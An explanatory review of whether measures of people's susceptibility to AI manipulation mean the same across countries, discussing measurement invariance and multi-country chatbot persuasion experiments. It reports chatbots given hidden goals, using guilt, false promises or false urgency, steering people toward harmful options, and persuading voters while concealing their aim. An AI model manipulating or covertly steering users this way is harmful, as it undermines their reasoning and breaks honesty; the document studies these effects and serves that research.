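# Whether measures of susceptibility to AI manipulation mean the same thing across cultures and languages

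## What a measure of susceptibility to AI manipulation records

AI manipulation occurs when an AI system influences a person by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Researchers mostly study it with experiments in which people state a view, talk to a chatbot instructed to push them one way, and state their view again. Sometimes participants also get a chance to act on that view by signing a petition or giving up money. The results now matter to regulators. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for companies that build large AI models, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assess.

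Most of this research has studied people in the United States and Britain. When an experiment is repeated in another country and the scores differ, people there may be easier or harder to manipulate, or the measure may work differently, so that the same score reflects a different amount of influence. The methods for telling these explanations apart come from cross-cultural psychology and survey research, where researchers were comparing questionnaires between countries long before chatbots existed.

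### Manipulation, propensity and efficacy

Persuasion, in its broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation avoids that examination, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the two as opposites, with persuasion transparent and manipulation covert. The papers differ mostly in vocabulary, but as a result "persuasion" can include manipulation in one paper and exclude it in another.

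A chatbot can also try to manipulate and fail, so Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the AI uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the AI, relative to a comparison group. In the public policy experiments, a model with a hidden goal used the tactics in 8.8% of its replies, and in 30.3% when it was also instructed to use them, but no outcome in that domain showed a difference in efficacy between the two versions. The instructed version was more effective on a few of the finance and health outcomes. Appeals to fear or guilt tended to go with less movement towards the model's position.

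Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy. The distinction matters because the outcome records whether a person changed their mind, but not why. The person may have responded to a sound argument that came two messages after a guilt trip. A gap between countries might therefore reflect how people respond to manipulation, or just how they respond to a chatbot that argues with them.

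Scores that rate the AI itself have a similar problem. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests, most with another AI model as the audience or judge, on the same fifteen models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests (1 would be perfect agreement). Part of the reason is that a model that refuses a manipulative task scores zero, the same as if it had tried and persuaded nobody, so the score mixes ability with willingness. The study had no human subjects and so can't compare countries, but it gives reason not to assume that tests with the same name measure the same thing.

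### The outcomes in use

In the oldest kind of measure, people report how persuadable they are. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), a questionnaire built for fraud research. It has 54 items in ten subscales, including self-control, social influence, attitudes towards advertising and need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking), and there is a 30-item short form. *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* uses a 26-item scale on which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements like "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures."

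Experiments with chatbots more often use a belief scale from 0 to 100. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a UK policy stance, hold a text conversation, and rate it again. The effect is the shift in points relative to people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Elite debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The scale is usually a single question. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) instead uses three 0–100 items that form one attitude score, and a separate question on whether people felt manipulated.

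Akbulut and colleagues turn the 0–100 scale into a yes-or-no outcome. Someone who starts on the opposite side from the AI counts as a "flip" if they cross 50; someone who starts neutral or on the AI's side counts as "strengthened" if they move further that way. This is easy to read but omits how far each person moved. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 does not. The same average shift will therefore produce more flips in a country where most people start near the middle.

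Other measures record actions. In the same study, people could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a civic group, stake a smaller bonus on an investment strategy, or give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues used real donations to Save the Children and found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

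Acts seem to be firmer evidence than ratings, and the two sometimes disagree. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who had watched an AI adviser get every answer wrong still followed its advice on 61% of final trials, yet rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 in a survey afterwards. A study that collected only ratings would have missed how often they followed the advice. But acts also reflect things other than the AI's influence. Whether someone signs a petition depends on how readily they sign petitions in general as well as on what they now believe, and giving up $3 is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others.

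### A trait of a person, or an effect of an experiment

Susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs or actions change in response to a given manipulation attempt. Researchers use the word for two different measurements of this change. Questionnaires measure susceptibility as a trait, a disposition that a person carries from one situation to the next. Experiments measure a treatment effect, which is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to talk to the AI and people randomly assigned to a control condition.

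Sabour and colleagues ran an experiment of the second sort. They gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas with four options, one good and three harmful, and had them rate each option out of 10 before and after a conversation with an AI assistant. Some people talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and some to one that had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5% with the tactics added. The treatment effect is the difference from the neutral assistant, about 29 percentage points. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a later version of the work in which the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, while participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

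Each participant was either exposed to the manipulative assistant or placed in a control group, so the experiment can measure the effect on a group but not on any individual. The size of that effect depends on what the control group did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the control group had a neutral chat, so the effect is everything the persuader achieved. Akbulut and colleagues instead had their control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so their study measures only what the AI added to slanted reading. In their health experiments, the cards worked unusually well and the AI's effect was the smallest of the three domains. They think the cards' effectiveness may partly explain the AI's smaller effect. Similarly, a country where people found the cards more convincing would look less susceptible to the AI.

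On current evidence, the trait does not predict the effect very well. Jones and colleagues gave the StP-II to US undergraduates in three experiments and found that, within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to being persuaded. When the three were pooled, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in the persuader's success rate. For comparison, when people learned the right answer after each round, an AI with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a uniformly bad record 21%. Modic and colleagues had validated the scale against another self-report, how believable people said they found ten kinds of scam, and even there the correlation was about 0.25.

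A trait counted as susceptibility can also go with better choices. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional dilemmas, people with more "normative commitment", a disposition to reciprocate and follow social norms, made better choices. On the scale used in the study of Arab Muslims, a readiness to return favours counts as a form of susceptibility. The two studies used different instruments and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a country with a high average on a persuadability questionnaire is not necessarily one where a chatbot changes more minds.

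### From a score to a latent variable

Nobody can observe persuadability directly, or an attitude for that matter. Both are latent variables: quantities that researchers infer from several recorded outcomes. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model that connects the two. For each item,

score = intercept + loading × latent value + error

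or in symbols *y* = *ν* + *λη* + *ε*. Here *y* is the answer a person gives to the item and *η* (eta) is their value on the latent variable. The loading *λ* (lambda) is how much the score changes when the latent variable rises by one unit. The intercept *ν* (nu) is the score to expect from a person whose latent variable is at zero. The error *ε* (epsilon) is whatever else affected the answer. Intercepts and loadings can differ from country to country.

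Suppose the item about listening to authority figures has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1 in country A, so a person with a latent value of 1 should answer 4. In country B, where it is good manners to agree with such a statement, the intercept is 4, so an equally persuadable person should answer 5. The countries then differ by one point on a seven-point scale with no difference in persuadability. Suppose instead that B has the same intercept as A but a loading of 0.5. A person in B who is one unit more persuadable than a neighbour then scores only half a point higher, so the item understates real differences within B.

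The latent variable in a belief scale is a person's attitude to the policy. Researchers measure susceptibility only when they compare attitudes between people who interacted with the AI and people who did not.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same latent value get the same expected score whichever group they belong to. It has three increasingly strict levels. Configural invariance requires that the same items reflect the same latent variable in every country, which is not enough to compare numbers. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and permits comparing how the latent variable relates to other things, such as whether persuadability falls with age as steeply in one country as in another. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and only then can researchers compare country averages. Those averages can still differ, as Leitgöb and colleagues stress,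 but the difference can then be interpreted as a difference in the latent variable.

Temperature scales illustrate metric invariance without scalar invariance. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, point out that Kelvin and Celsius have the same size of degree but zero points 273 degrees apart. Comparing a reading on one scale with a reading on the other requires knowing this offset, and cross-cultural researchers rarely know the equivalent offset between groups' scores. But a rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales. They therefore argue that before-and-after changes can be comparable across cultures even where the scores themselves are not.

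The development of the StP-II shows how easily this issue can be overlooked. Modic and colleagues used a sample of 779 people, 48% born in India and 46% in the United States. They split the sample at random, found the same ten factors in both parts, and inferred that the structure was robust. But both parts included people born in each country, so the agreement between them is not evidence that the items work alike in the two countries. Testing that would require splitting the sample by country and comparing the loadings and intercepts.

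### Concept, method and item

Cross-cultural psychologists use "bias" for any case where differences in scores do not correspond to differences in what a test is meant to measure, and they look for it in three places.

The concept being measured may differ between cultures. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) gives the example of happiness, which North Americans tend to derive from personal achievement and East Asians tend to define through relationships. A questionnaire about achievement would miss much of what the second group means by the word. The same problem could affect "manipulation" if people in different places disagree about which kinds of pressure from an adviser are unacceptable.

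The method of asking can distort answers even when everyone understands the concept the same way. Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine interviewers asking young people face to face about soft drugs in France, where the law is stricter, and in the Netherlands. The French might sound more disapproving only because they are more careful about what they tell a stranger. This bias tends to shift all of a country's answers in the same direction, so it looks like a real difference between the countries.

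The fault may also lie in a single item. One questionnaire on social desirability, the habit of giving answers that make one look good, asks people whether they always check their car's safety before a long trip. He and van de Vijver note that this item does not apply to most college students in developing countries. Statisticians call it differential item functioning when people matched on the latent variable answer an item differently depending on their group.

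Whether any of these is a flaw depends on what the instrument is used to claim. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of a geography question, "What is the capital of Poland?" It works well for comparing how many pupils in each country know that fact, but as a test of geographical knowledge it favours pupils who live near Poland. Similarly, counting petition signatures is enough to show that more people signed in one country than in another after talking to the AI. But if the signatures are used to measure susceptibility to manipulation, differences in how readily people in each country sign petitions can bias the comparison.

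## What experiments run in several countries have found

At least three large studies have randomly assigned people in more than one country to different versions of a task involving a chatbot. In two, the chatbot tried to change people's minds. In the third, researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot seemed and measured how much people trusted it. All three found differences between countries, but these are hard to interpret, either because other things changed along with the country or because the sample in each country was small.

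### The AI's effect with three countries combined

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. About a third, the control group, read six of the slanted flip cards. The others talked for at least five turns to one of the two versions of the model, both of which had the hidden goal. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering") and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive ("non-explicit steering").

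Each experiment had four outcomes: belief flips, strengthened beliefs and two actions. A belief counted as strengthened only if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, while someone who started at 90 only had to reach 95. One action was free (signing a petition, or agreeing to consult a financial or health adviser), and the other cost participants bonus money.

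Akbulut and colleagues report the AI's effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 316 people strengthened their belief under explicit steering and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI had no more effect than the cards.

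| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Flipped belief | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Free commitment | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

*Odds ratios against the flip cards, all three countries combined. Explicit steering comes before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. † marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.*

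The AI changed beliefs more than actions, and it was most effective in finance. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety guardrails on health topics may have made it less engaging. Participants rated that version's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in public policy.

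However, this ranking of the domains depends on the control group, and using only the shares for the AI groups would reverse it. Under explicit steering, the share of people who strengthened their belief was lowest in finance, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance has the largest odds ratio because only 17% of the people who read the finance cards strengthened their belief, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards.

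### India, Britain and the United States

Akbulut and colleagues published odds ratios only for the three countries combined. They compared countries by the share of participants who showed each outcome, pooling all the conditions, including the control group. A third of the people counted in each country's figure had therefore never talked to the AI, so a country can have a high figure even if the AI did not have a large effect there.

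Chi-squared tests, which check whether counts differ by more than chance would produce, showed that the frequency of every outcome in every domain differed between at least two of the countries. When the countries were compared in pairs, 22 of the 24 comparisons involving India were statistically significant. The two exceptions were comparisons with the UK on belief flips, one in policy and one in finance.

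Results from Britain and the United States were more alike. Akbulut and colleagues write that 9 of 14 comparisons between the two were non-significant, but their results table lists only 12, of which 7 were non-significant. More than half were non-significant by either count.

Of the five significant differences between Britain and the US, two were in beliefs about public policy and three were in commitments of money, one in each domain. In the policy experiments, for example, Americans were more likely than Britons to donate. Commitments that cost no money did not differ significantly in any domain. It would be odd for the two groups to respond differently to an AI only when money was at stake. A simpler explanation is that they differ in how readily they give up a small bonus, whatever the AI does.

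In both health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to make commitments, whether free or monetary, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs, which raises the same question. They may have acted on the AI's advice without becoming surer of it, or they may have been more willing to sign, consult and pay in general.

The petition measure does not rule out the second explanation. Participants always saw a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted as a success if the petition also matched the position the AI or the cards had argued for. A person who agreed with the AI from the start and signed without changing their view would therefore count as a success.

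India stood out least on belief flips, the outcome closest to the ordinary idea of changing someone's mind. This may be partly because fewer than half the participants started on the opposing side and could flip, so those tests had less chance of detecting a difference. Still, anyone arguing that Indians are more susceptible to AI manipulation would have to rely mostly on the acts, and the Indian results on belief strengthening in health and policy suggest the opposite.

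Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another and that developers should test models where they deploy them. The first conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data, but the tests can't show whether the AI itself had a different effect in India. The policies and investment funds in the tasks also differed between India and the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues report no test of measurement invariance.

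### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, estimated a chatbot's effect on candidate preference separately for each country. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, wrote about an issue that mattered to them, exchanged messages with the chatbot and rated the candidates again. The chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for one candidate or the other, and the effect is the difference in final preference between the two groups.

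| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | President, 2024 | Federal, April 2025 | President, May 2025 |
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Topic of conversation | Policy or personality | Policy | Policy |
| Time before the vote | Over a month | Last week | Last two weeks |
| Gap in points (95% interval) | 2.9 (2.0–3.7) | 10.0 (7.5–12.6) | 9.9 (6.7–13.2) |

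No group had a neutral conversation, so the gap combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. In Canada and Poland, people moved about five points towards whichever candidate the chatbot favoured. Even the American effect is large for politics. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

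Taken at face value, the results show that Canadians and Poles were more than three times as persuadable as Americans. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* described the reason for the difference as hard to pinpoint. This is because, in this design, the countries differed in several other ways that could each have affected the result.

One difference between the experiments is the topic of conversation. Half of the Americans discussed the candidates' personal qualities, which moved people less than policy did. From Lin and colleagues' regression, the American effect works out at about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 2 for personality conversations. The Canadian and Polish conversations were all about policy, so it is fairer to compare their 10 points with 3.8, which makes the difference smaller but still sizeable.

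The timing differed too. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters* reports that the conversations took place in the final week before the vote in Canada and the final two weeks in Poland. The American conversations took place early enough for the researchers to ask the same people again, over a month later, how likely they were to vote. People may be harder to persuade just before an election, when they have heard most of the arguments. If so, the timing would have narrowed the difference between the countries rather than caused it, but nobody has tested this.

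The candidates themselves are probably more important. By autumn 2024, most Americans had held a firm opinion of Donald Trump for years. Lin and colleagues modelled people's final preferences, using their preferences before the conversation as the main predictor. The model accounted for 94% of the variation in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Americans' views of these two candidates were more settled, which reflects that particular election as much as it reflects Americans in general.

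Another experiment from the same project supports this reading. Lin and colleagues had Massachusetts voters talk to a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people who started without a strong view (between 20 and 80 on the scale), those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it. These people had more room to change their views than a typical voter in the presidential experiment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the effect within one country ranged from about 3 to 23 points depending on the question, which is more than it varied between countries.

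The chatbots' instructions mattered about as much. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. With those chatbots, the gap between the two groups was about 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and about 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. The figures in the table come from participants whose chatbots had the standard instructions (766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland). The AI models also varied. The Canadian experiment used versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, and the Polish one used GPT and DeepSeek. In the US, one AI agent decided whether to search the web, a second ran the search and a third wrote the reply.

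The size of the measured effect can also depend on which voting question people answer. Poland elects its president in two rounds, so after each conversation Lin and colleagues asked Polish participants how they would vote in both the first round, with the full field of candidates, and a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. Compared with the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot raised support for Nawrocki by 6.3 percentage points on the first question and 13.3 on the second. Canadians were choosing a party in their local district, so a comparison of vote choice between countries would partly reflect their electoral systems.

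Exploratory analyses suggest that the AI influenced different kinds of people in each country. In Canada, the best predictor of a large effect was how much a person trusted AI in general. In Poland, it was age, with older people influenced less. The predictors would probably be more alike if susceptibility were a single trait that worked the same way everywhere, but analyses of this kind are unstable and the two experiments differed in other ways.

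It is also unclear how much of this was manipulation. The chatbots were mostly polite and relied on facts, though some were wrong, and that is closer to rational persuasion. But Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them, and concealing the aim is one mark of manipulation. (According to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but this does not fit the published procedure.)

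Lin and colleagues' supplement lists many robustness checks but no test of measurement invariance. They measured candidate preference with a single question, so they had no set of items whose loadings and intercepts they could compare between countries.

### Trust in a humanlike chatbot

The study with the widest geographic reach, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a more humanlike chatbot makes people trust it more. It did not involve persuasion, but it bears on manipulation because many researchers worry that people who see a chatbot as human will be easier to mislead.

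The researchers began by surveying 1,100 people, 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Participants talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food, then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). Most used the main language of their country, and Nigerians used English. The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

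A difference of 0.7 on a five-point scale is large, but reading it as a difference in perception assumes that people in all ten countries use the scale in the same way. Asking about consciousness directly may also have produced some of the high ratings. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did so, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not. People talked instead about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies.

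Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then ran the experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The chatbot had either a human emoji, a local first name, informal language and uneven response times, or a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. It was also either warm and curious about the user, or factual and focused on the task. Each participant got one of the four combinations.

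The researchers measured trust in two ways. Participants answered questions, such as how much they trusted the AI system, and played a trust game for money. In the game, a participant starts with 100 points and decides how many to send to the AI. The points sent are tripled, and the AI then chooses how many to give back. Sending more points indicates more trust, because the AI may keep them all.

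In the six countries combined, the most humanlike version scored about 0.39 points higher on the humanlike scale than the least humanlike one, and people sent it more messages. But they did not trust it with more points in the game. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out all but small effects.

The results for individual countries were more varied. In Brazil, humanlike design made people report more trust in the AI, more interest in using it again and a stronger sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, a humanlike but factual version lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a design that builds trust in one country may undermine it in another, and that rules for AI should account for culture.

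The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations or more. The effect on the number of messages, one of the clearest in the pooled data, was 0.25 standard deviations. With 100 people per group, an experiment in one country would miss a true effect of that size more often than not. So the lack of a significant result in Egypt, for example, is weak evidence that Egyptians respond differently from Brazilians.

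Some of these results may also be false positives. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 estimates. Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of them would be significant at the usual 5% level. The Brazilian and Japanese results are each consistent across several outcomes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the outcomes come from the same people and are probably correlated. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about countries from them.

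Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' summary of their basic finding also differs from their detailed results. They say humanlike design reliably made the chatbot seem more human in all the countries they sampled. But in the country-by-country estimates, the most humanlike version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. If the design changes didn't make the chatbot seem more human to Japanese participants, their lower trust can't be a reaction to its seeming human.

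The article reports no invariance test. The researchers chose the ten rating items to capture different aspects of how people see a chatbot and did not combine them into a single score. They did adjust for one difference between languages, the number of words or word fragments needed to express the same thing, by rescaling the length of people's messages within each country. A high score therefore means that someone wrote a lot compared with others in the same country. This removes the effect of language, but it also means that average message length cannot be compared between countries.

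### Where the participants live

The two studies that tried to change people's minds together cover only five countries, and about 70% of their participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Only Schimmelpfennig and colleagues included people from Africa, Latin America or East Asia, and participants in that study talked with a chatbot about food.

This is nonetheless an improvement on earlier work, which Akbulut and colleagues say focused mainly on public policy and on samples from the US and UK. The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, shows that the version sent to referees covered only the US, and one referee listed a "U.S.-centric focus" among its limitations. The published article also includes Canada and Poland, and their later addition may be why the three experiments differ in so many details.

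Some of the narrowness comes from practical choices. Jones and colleagues recruited only US residents whose first language was English for an experiment that paired people with each other as well as with an AI. They needed many participants online at once, and the recruitment platform Prolific could supply them. Restricting the sample this way keeps language differences from affecting the results, but the experiment provides no evidence about anyone else.

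*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdWorks. Participants joined a conversation in which one AI agent tried to persuade and another responded to its arguments. They tended to be persuaded when the second agent was. Comparing a single-country result like this with an American one does little to show how the two countries differ, because the task, the chatbot and the recruitment differ as well. The Japanese researchers, for instance, accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on past jobs.

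Results may also differ between countries because most of these chatbots are American, and so are foreign to participants everywhere else. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told some participants that they would be talking to a model from the US and others that it came from China, when in fact everyone talked to GPT-4o. The supposed origin made no difference to how persuasive the model was. This makes it less likely that a chatbot's nationality explains the gaps between countries, although people in a country with a strained relationship with the US or China might react differently.

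Access to AI models can limit which countries a study includes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had planned a Chinese sample but dropped it because they could not reach OpenAI's model from China. If they had used a Chinese model there instead, any difference between China and the other countries might have come from the model.

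## Testing whether a scale works the same way in each country

Survey researchers normally test measurement invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, checking the three levels in order, from structure to loadings to intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review suggesting that very few comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before comparing groups. The multi-country chatbot experiments didn't test for it either, so the available results come from questionnaires on related subjects, such as resisting peer pressure and spotting fake news.

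### Three models, each stricter than the last

Factor analysis works because answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together. In an example from Leitgöb and colleagues, people who want to welcome immigrants into the country usually also want to support them when they arrive, because the same attitude shapes both answers.

In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items reflect which latent variable. Software then searches for the loadings, intercepts and error variances that best reproduce each item's average, its variance and its covariance with every other item (how strongly the two move together). The multi-group version does this for all the countries at once.

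The first model requires only that the same items go with the same latent variable in every country. If it fits badly, or if some items have very low loadings in one country, configural invariance fails and there is no common quantity to compare. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a likely case from a nine-country survey, which asked people how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items in a scale move together and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was a fairly high 0.77 in Germany but only 0.30 in China. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.2 out of 7, Russia 4.5 and the United States 3.2. The average of the three answers may be a rough measure of trust in great powers for Germans, but for Chinese respondents it mixes feelings about their own country with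 views of two foreign ones.

The second model has one set of loadings for all countries. The third also has one set of intercepts, but lets each country have its own latent average, since countries may really differ in the trait being measured. Each restriction leaves the software fewer numbers to adjust, so the model can't match the data more closely than before, and researchers check how much worse the match gets.

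### How much loss of fit is too much

The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square statistic (χ²), which measures the total mismatch between the model and the data. It grows with sample size, so in a survey of thousands of people, even a trivial difference in one loading can be statistically significant. Researchers therefore rely mostly on two indices calculated from it.

The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model against a baseline in which the items are unrelated to each other:

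CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀)

The zeros mark the baseline model. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the software estimates. A CFI of 0.95 means the model removes 95% of the baseline's mismatch.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the mismatch per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of people, *N*. For a single group it is:

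RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (*N* − 1))]

Lower is better. By convention, a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06 count as good.

The cut-offs for *changes* in fit come from simulations. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) generated data with known differences between groups and recorded how the indices responded. *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale* (Tang, Lam and Garrett, 2024) gives the resulting rule for samples of more than 300. Invariance fails if CFI drops by 0.010 or more and RMSEA rises by 0.015 or more. SRMR, which is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those in the model, can be used instead of RMSEA. Its limit is a rise of 0.030 for loadings and 0.010 for intercepts. Many researchers look mainly at CFI.

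Most simulations of this kind compared two groups. In 2014, Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina simulated surveys with many countries. They proposed loosening the limits for the loadings to a CFI drop of 0.020 and an RMSEA rise of 0.030, but keeping the limits for the intercepts at 0.010 on both. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a stricter limit, a CFI change of 0.002, worked well in their simulations.

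So a drop of 0.005 passes under one respectable rule and fails under another. Group sizes also affect the result. Chen found that the same fault changes the indices less when the groups are unequal, so a survey with one large national sample and one small one can pass more easily than a balanced survey.

### A worked example

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and let η be a person's attitude in standard deviations. The expected score is 50 + 10η in country A and 56 + 7η in country B.

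| Attitude (η) | Score in A | Score in B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| 0 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | −3 |

Two people at η = 0 have the same attitude, but the one in B scores 6 points higher. Subtracting 6 from every score in B would not make the scores comparable, because the gap shrinks as attitudes become more favourable and then reverses. The metric test checks whether the loadings differ (10 against 7), and the scalar test checks whether the intercepts differ (50 against 56). Researchers test the loadings first because, if they differ, the size of the gap depends on the attitude being compared.

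No statistical method can detect either fault from this item alone. If attitudes in both countries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, scores in B will average 56 with a standard deviation of 7 (leaving out random error). But the scores would look the same if the item worked in B as it does in A and people in B had more favourable and more uniform attitudes, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

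If the scale has two more items that follow 50 + 10η in both countries, all three items average 50 in A, and each pair has a covariance of 10 × 10 = 100. In B, the two sound items average 50 and the faulty one averages 56. The covariance is 100 for the two sound items and 70 for each pair that includes the faulty one. The metric model assumes the same loadings in both countries, which would make the three covariances in B equal, so it fits badly. If the intercepts were the same too, a more favourable attitude in B would raise all three averages by the same amount and could not produce 50, 50 and 56. A researcher who skipped the tests and averaged the items would report 50 for A and 52 for B, even though attitudes in the two countries are identical.

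All three tests can still miss a serious bias that affects every answer alike, such as general politeness towards whoever is asking. If all three items in B followed 56 + 7η, their averages would all be 56 and their covariances all 49. The scalar model would then fit perfectly, with B's latent average at 0.6. Chen found a milder version of this problem in simulations. When the bias ran in the same direction on every affected item, the loss of fit did not grow steadily with the number of biased items.

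### Repairs when a test fails

Scales often fail the scalar test when a study covers many countries. The problem is common enough that the OECD, which runs large international surveys, contracted experts to advise on it. Their advice appeared as *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies* (2019).

One remedy is to accept partial invariance. The researcher finds the items that caused the loss of fit, lets their loadings or intercepts differ between countries, and keeps the others equal. In the example with one faulty item, the comparison would then depend on the two sound items, and the estimated difference between A and B would correctly be zero. Under a common rule, at least two items per latent variable must keep equal loadings and intercepts.

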